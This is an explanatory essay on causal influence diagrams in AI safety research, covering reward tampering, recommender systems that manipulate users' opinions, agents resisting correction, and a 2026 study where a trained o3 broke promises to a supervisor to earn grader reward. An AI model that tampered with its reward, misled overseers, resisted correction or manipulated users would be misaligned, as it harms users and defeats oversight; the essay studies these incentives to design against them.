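A counterfactual oracle can learn only from questions whose answers eventually become known. Waiting for the answer takes too long for a question such as how to keep the climate healthy for the next 100 years. In debate, two systems argue for rival answers, and the one that convinces the user gets the reward. Every path from a system's arguments to its reward runs through the user's judgement, so a persuasive wrong answer can win.

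In iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), weaker systems answer simpler parts of a hard question, and the user combines their answers into a best guess. A stronger system trains on that guess, then helps train the next system.

Comprehensive AI services, a proposal by Eric Drexler, replaces the single general agent with many services that each pursue a narrow, short-term goal and pass their outputs to one another. The diagram can show each service as an agent, but the collection as a whole isn't well described as one.

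### The objections of 2019

Everitt and colleagues posted the June paper on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, and asked for comments. One critic praised the diagrams but denied that counterfactual oracles fix the incentive. The argument that they do assumes that the automated grader measures the right thing and that the system can't manipulate the grader. An author agreed that the argument is valid only under those assumptions. Armstrong and O'Rourke had stated the assumption about manipulation in 2017, but the diagram doesn't show it because it has no separate node for the grader.

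Wei Dai addressed the same problem in a 2019 forum post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. Dai first argued that a grader would be secure if it only measured the distance between a stored answer and an independently obtained correct one, then added a note about a change of mind. The discussion below the post distinguished a system that tries to match the correct answer from one that tries to make the grader report a low error. The two behave identically until the second finds a way to tamper with the grader, so it's impossible to tell them apart by their scores before then.

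The first critic also objected to the paper's claim that a trained agent acts as if it were optimising its training reward, because a different goal may better explain the agent's behaviour. The author conceded that they should probably weaken the claim somewhat. The concession is serious because if the agent pursues something else, the diagram has the wrong utility node and the paths leading to it predict the wrong behaviour.

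In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested to what extent language models do what they believe earns reward. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described an automated grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, while the other copy's documents described the reverse.

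Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The late version's behaviour thus depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader, much as the June paper's claim would suggest, and this dependence had grown during training. But the experiments used coding environments, and Højmark and colleagues caution that a model may seek reward in one context and not in another. They also note that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing reward at all. Anyone who draws a trained system with its training reward as the utility node therefore needs evidence that the system seeks that reward on that kind of task.

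Another critic on the forum doubted that the diagrams were much use in general, because each node stands for a complicated function, and what is inside the nodes usually matters more than how they connect. The critic added that people can divide a system into nodes in different ways, which makes comparisons unreliable, and gave the diagrams of CIRL and IDA as an example. The author answered that these two proposals are specified at different levels of detail, and that drawing them makes this noticeable. CIRL is roughly the idea that the agent should somehow infer preferences from actions, whereas IDA is a fairly detailed training procedure.

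In the bedroom example, the arrows are enough to show that reward modelling may reward an agent for asking a leading question. Whether a CIRL agent would avoid asking one depends on what it assumes about people's answers, which the arrows don't show.

Holtman ran into a similar limit in 2019 when trying to draw indifference methods, which adjust an agent's rewards so that it has no reason to care whether people stop or change it. The diagrams could show these methods in action, but the adjustment did not appear in the graph's structure. Holtman later used two diagrams, one for the world the agent learns from and one for the imagined world in which it plans.

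## What happened when others used and tested the method

Legg and his co-authors also used the diagrams to redesign a system to remove an unwanted incentive. Their main example, in *Agent Incentives*, is a program that chooses which posts to show someone and is rewarded for clicks. In the diagram, the posts affect clicks both directly and through the person's opinions. Because opinions lie on a path from the decision to the utility, the program may have an instrumental control incentive on them, meaning that it may gain by changing them. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. The program could then get more reward by showing posts that stir up strong feelings.

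The redesign rewards the program for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. A separately trained model predicts clicks from the person's original opinions, so the diagram has no arrow from changed opinions to the utility. The program is still rewarded for choosing posts that the person would have wanted to see. The model must not learn the effect of earlier posts, and one way to prevent this is to train it on the clicks each post gets when offered alone.

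An example from the online discussion of the design shows the difference. A site shows a person five posts in a row, and the person leaves at the first one they don't click. They have a 50% chance of clicking each cat post. They have only a 40% chance of clicking the first panda post, but if they click it, they become so fond of pandas that they click all the others. Five panda posts get 2 clicks on average and five cat posts get 0.97, so a program rewarded for actual clicks chooses pandas. The redesigned program ignores the new fondness, so it values the panda posts at 0.66 clicks and shows cats.

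### A counterexample from a game

In 2021, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argued that this kind of redesign can fail. In their example, an algorithm chooses opponents for a game's new players and earns reward when the players buy weapons. A player who loses to an opponent with an expensive weapon may think the weapon caused the loss and buy one. The redesigned algorithm predicts purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons, so it should gain nothing by changing that ranking.

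This works if the opponent affects only the ranking. Suppose one possible opponent has a plain longsword and the other has a flashy sword that costs more but is no better. The player learns from either opponent that swords are useful. With the ranking held at its original value, the algorithm predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword either way.

Now suppose a mace replaces the flashy sword. The mace is also no better than the longsword and costs more. An opponent with a mace also teaches the player how to use one, so the player's knowledge and ranking change together. The algorithm is given only the first two rows of this table, but the redesign requires it to predict the third.

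| Opponent's weapon | Weapon the player learns about | Player's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Longsword | Equal, as at first | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace | Mace is better | Mace |
| Mace | Mace | Equal, as at first | Never observed |

Two models fit the first two rows equally well. The missing entry is "longsword" if the ranking determines the purchase and "mace" if knowledge determines it. An algorithm that has learned the second model will keep choosing opponents with maces, just as it would have without the redesign. More data may not solve the problem, because the third row may occur only in unusual cases. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. The algorithm would then base its treatment of every player on the artist's purchase.

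Everitt agreed that an agent may change a variable as a side effect, even without an instrumental control incentive on it. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater, because the algorithm can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the ranking. Everitt accepted that there might be subtleties there, and he and his colleagues added the criticism to their list of limitations to analyse.

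Armstrong seems right that side effects don't cover the case of the mace. A more detailed diagram would help by showing a remaining path from the choice of opponent through the player's knowledge to the predicted purchase. The designer could then hold knowledge fixed as well. But every variable held fixed leaves the algorithm less information for comparing opponents, and eventually its choices would be no better than random.

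### Influence as a side effect

The chapter of Carey's thesis that Legg co-authored adds a concept that covers side effects. There is an **impact incentive** on X if every optimal policy π moves X far enough from where a baseline policy π′ would have left it:

E[δ(X_π, X_π′)] > c

Here δ measures the distance between the two values of X, and c is a chosen threshold. The graph allows an impact incentive if X and some utility node are both downstream of the decision, even if X doesn't lie between them. In the redesigned recommender, the graph rules out an instrumental control incentive on opinions but allows an impact incentive, because the posts still affect them. For example, the most persuasive videos may be the ones a person would have clicked on anyway.

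A designer could penalise the program for moving opinions away from the baseline. The penalty adds a path from the posts through opinions to the utility, so the program has an instrumental control incentive to keep opinions where they were. Carey recommends such a penalty when designers know how a variable should behave, such as when they want a recommender to counteract extremist material that other people post. If users should stay free to develop new interests, Carey prefers to remove the incentive and let their opinions drift.

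### Reward tampering

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues applied the diagrams to proposals that other researchers had mostly developed without using them. They compared several of these proposals on a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. The user corrects the reward function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain squares. The table shows the behaviour they derived for an optimal agent of each design.

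| Design | Behaviour on the grid | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both | Tampers with the reward function |
| Current reward function, planning for later changes to it | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | Resists correction |
| Current reward function, ignoring later changes to it | Accepts correction and gathers diamonds | May have to undo earlier work |
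| Learning the user's preferences directly, as in CIRL | Goes to the user first, then gathers diamonds | Needs a correct model of how people express preferences |
| Reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Gathers diamonds | May ignore a real correction |

The last four designs all remove a causal path through which the agent could benefit from tampering. They either use the present reward function to evaluate future outcomes or make reward depend on something the agent can't influence.

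An agent can also give a reward function misleading input without changing the function itself, for example by taping pictures of diamonds to its own camera. One remedy is to base reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on the camera image. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly.

Another remedy bases reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. Such a function could in principle reward only the right behaviour, but programming that behaviour directly would usually be easier. This remedy doesn't cut a causal link as the others do, so the 2021 blog post's description of all the solutions as cutting one was slightly too broad.

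Drawing the proposals as diagrams also exposed assumptions that are easy to miss in a written description. Most of the results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read the reward function, an agent may gain by changing it to convince them that it will cooperate.

### An experiment with a simulated recommender

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turned the idea of cutting links into a general training method. They call part of the environment "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. People's political beliefs may be an example. Their method scores each action as though the delicate part had developed as it would under some default behaviour.

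In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The redesigned agent calculates its reward as if the person always stayed on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short way. The researchers regard that flexibility as desirable in many cases, though it means the agent has no reason to help the person out of the river.

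Farquhar and colleagues then tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The system received a reward of 1 for each click. Users who clicked came back more often, and users grew more interested in whatever they were shown. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful systems replaced the least successful ones, which favoured systems that made users more predictable. The researchers changed the score used for this selection so that it no longer rewarded changes in users' preferences. They tried three default assumptions about those preferences: that they stayed fixed, that they drifted slightly towards each user's favourite topic, or that they developed as they would have under random recommendations.

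Over 100 runs of 2,000 steps each, all three versions reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% added training time. Some drift remained. Even random recommendations caused some, because users came to like whatever they saw. Accurate recommendations also show people the same topics more often, which speeds up the drift. Removing the incentive therefore helps only to the extent that influence without an incentive is harmless. Farquhar and colleagues point out that several earlier proposals, including current-RF optimisation, make the same assumption without stating it.

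The method requires knowing what would happen if preferences developed as they would by default while everything else responded to the actual recommendations. Outside a simulator, experiments alone can't reveal this for effects that take more than one time step, so the designer has to add assumptions.

### Where the diagram comes from

All of these results depend on having the right diagram, and two reasonable diagrams of the same system can imply different incentives. Carey gives an example that he credits to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. A Q-learning agent estimates how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram represents the whole system as maximising reward, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the next state of the world. If it represents only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, the next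 state is a side effect and the incentive disappears.

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues proposed settling such questions by experiment. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse will start going left once it learns of this. That change in behavior shows that the mouse is making a decision and that the cheese is its goal.

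Kenton and colleagues present three algorithms. The first uses experiments to find which rules of behaviour respond to which changes in the world. The second uses those findings to identify the decision and utility nodes, and the third works backwards from a finished diagram. They prove all three correct under stated assumptions, including that the experimenter can measure and change the rules as well as the ordinary variables.

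By this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the heater started cooling the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if the heater cooled the room. Similarly, the training process of a reinforcement learning system usually counts as an agent, but the frozen policy it produces usually doesn't.

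*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues don't define which variables count as rules. The same causal model can be written with or without separate variables for the rules, and the group's algorithm finds an agent only when those variables are included. The paper also describes the algorithm as theoretical and impractical to apply. These are serious objections to using the algorithm to settle disputes about diagrams, since the answer still depends on how someone chose to describe the system.

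In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) imagine changing an agent's environment in many ways and recording the agent's best policy each time. For almost all decision problems of the kind they study, these policies are enough to reconstruct the environment's causal graph and the probabilities of all variables upstream of the utility. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall in utility when that shortfall is small. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find nearly optimal policies after such changes.

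The fitness tracker example shows how the reconstruction works. Suppose the tracker is broken and 80% of users are highly active, but we don't know that figure. We force activity to be low for a growing share of users and tell the system what share. The system keeps giving the advice for high activity until the share reaches 37.5%, when half of all users are highly active (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5). We can work back to the 80% from the point where the advice changes.

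The proof excludes tasks in which the agent's decision affects its utility through the environment, so it covers the tracker's advice but not the heating controller. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title states the same result "even under mediation", which would cover the controller. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues for a similar conclusion about general agents, as its title indicates.

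### Several decisions and several agents

The February 2019 paper was subtitled *Part I: Single Decision Settings*, and work on larger problems followed under other titles. By 2021, Everitt and colleagues were reporting on diagrams for several agents and on PyCID, a software library that applies the incentive tests automatically. One of their examples is a customer who threatens to buy only at a discount. The diagram shows that the customer's choice can be analysed separately from the shop's. That analysis shows that the threat is empty if the customer would rather pay full price than go without.

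When an agent makes several decisions, its incentive at one can depend on what it does at another. Carey's example is a lock that opens only if the agent enters 9 twice. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit if it first enters 9, but not if it first enters 8, because then nothing it enters will open the lock. Carey proves that the single-decision tests for response, instrumental control and impact incentives can still rule out incentives in such problems if one treats the other decisions as chance nodes.

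A complete test for value of information is harder to find. Van Merwijk and colleagues found one in 2022 for problems with "sufficient recall", which roughly means that the agent can work out its decisions one at a time. In June 2024, Carey described the general problem as still open. Proving that an observation can matter requires constructing a case in which the agent does worse without it. In some diagrams, the obvious constructions fail because the agent can encode the missing information in its other decisions and read it back later.

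### Language models and Carey's assessment

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models. Carey cites work by Ward and colleagues (2024) that tests for something like an instrumental control incentive by observing a model's behaviour. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) uses causal influence diagrams in prompts for language-model agents. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

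*MONA* (2025) applies the 2021 test for instrumental control incentives. MONA is a training method that rewards each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval, but not for what happens later. The test shows that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can have an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent can have an incentive to control only the current step's state and reward. This rules out an incentive to set up a reward hack over several steps. A MONA agent still has an incentive to control the overseer's approval, so this result doesn't rule out misleading the overseer.

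Carey wrote in 2024 that only a handful of studies had tried the incentive concepts in practical experiments. He thought one reason was that the concepts require causal knowledge that is hard to obtain. To stop a recommender from manipulating people, for example, designers need to know either how the system models its own influence or how people's preferences would develop without it. Most leading AI systems don't use explicit causal models, and data on users can be expensive. Designers who have plenty of experimental data may be able to measure a property such as fairness directly, without the diagrams. The tests are most useful when someone knows which variables affect which, but not by how much.

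Richens and Everitt's theorem suggests that designers might get the missing knowledge from the agent. Carey doubts this will be easy. Real systems can't adapt to every change, so they may not have learned a full causal model, and whatever they have learned may be spread over millions of internal weights. The theorem also concerns what happens when someone changes a variable, whereas instrumental control incentives are defined by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise in the same case, which is harder to establish from data.

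Carey's other main reservation is that the graphical tests don't measure how strong an incentive is, though safety often depends on it. He recommends that future researchers start from a particular safety problem and use the incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and looking for applications later.
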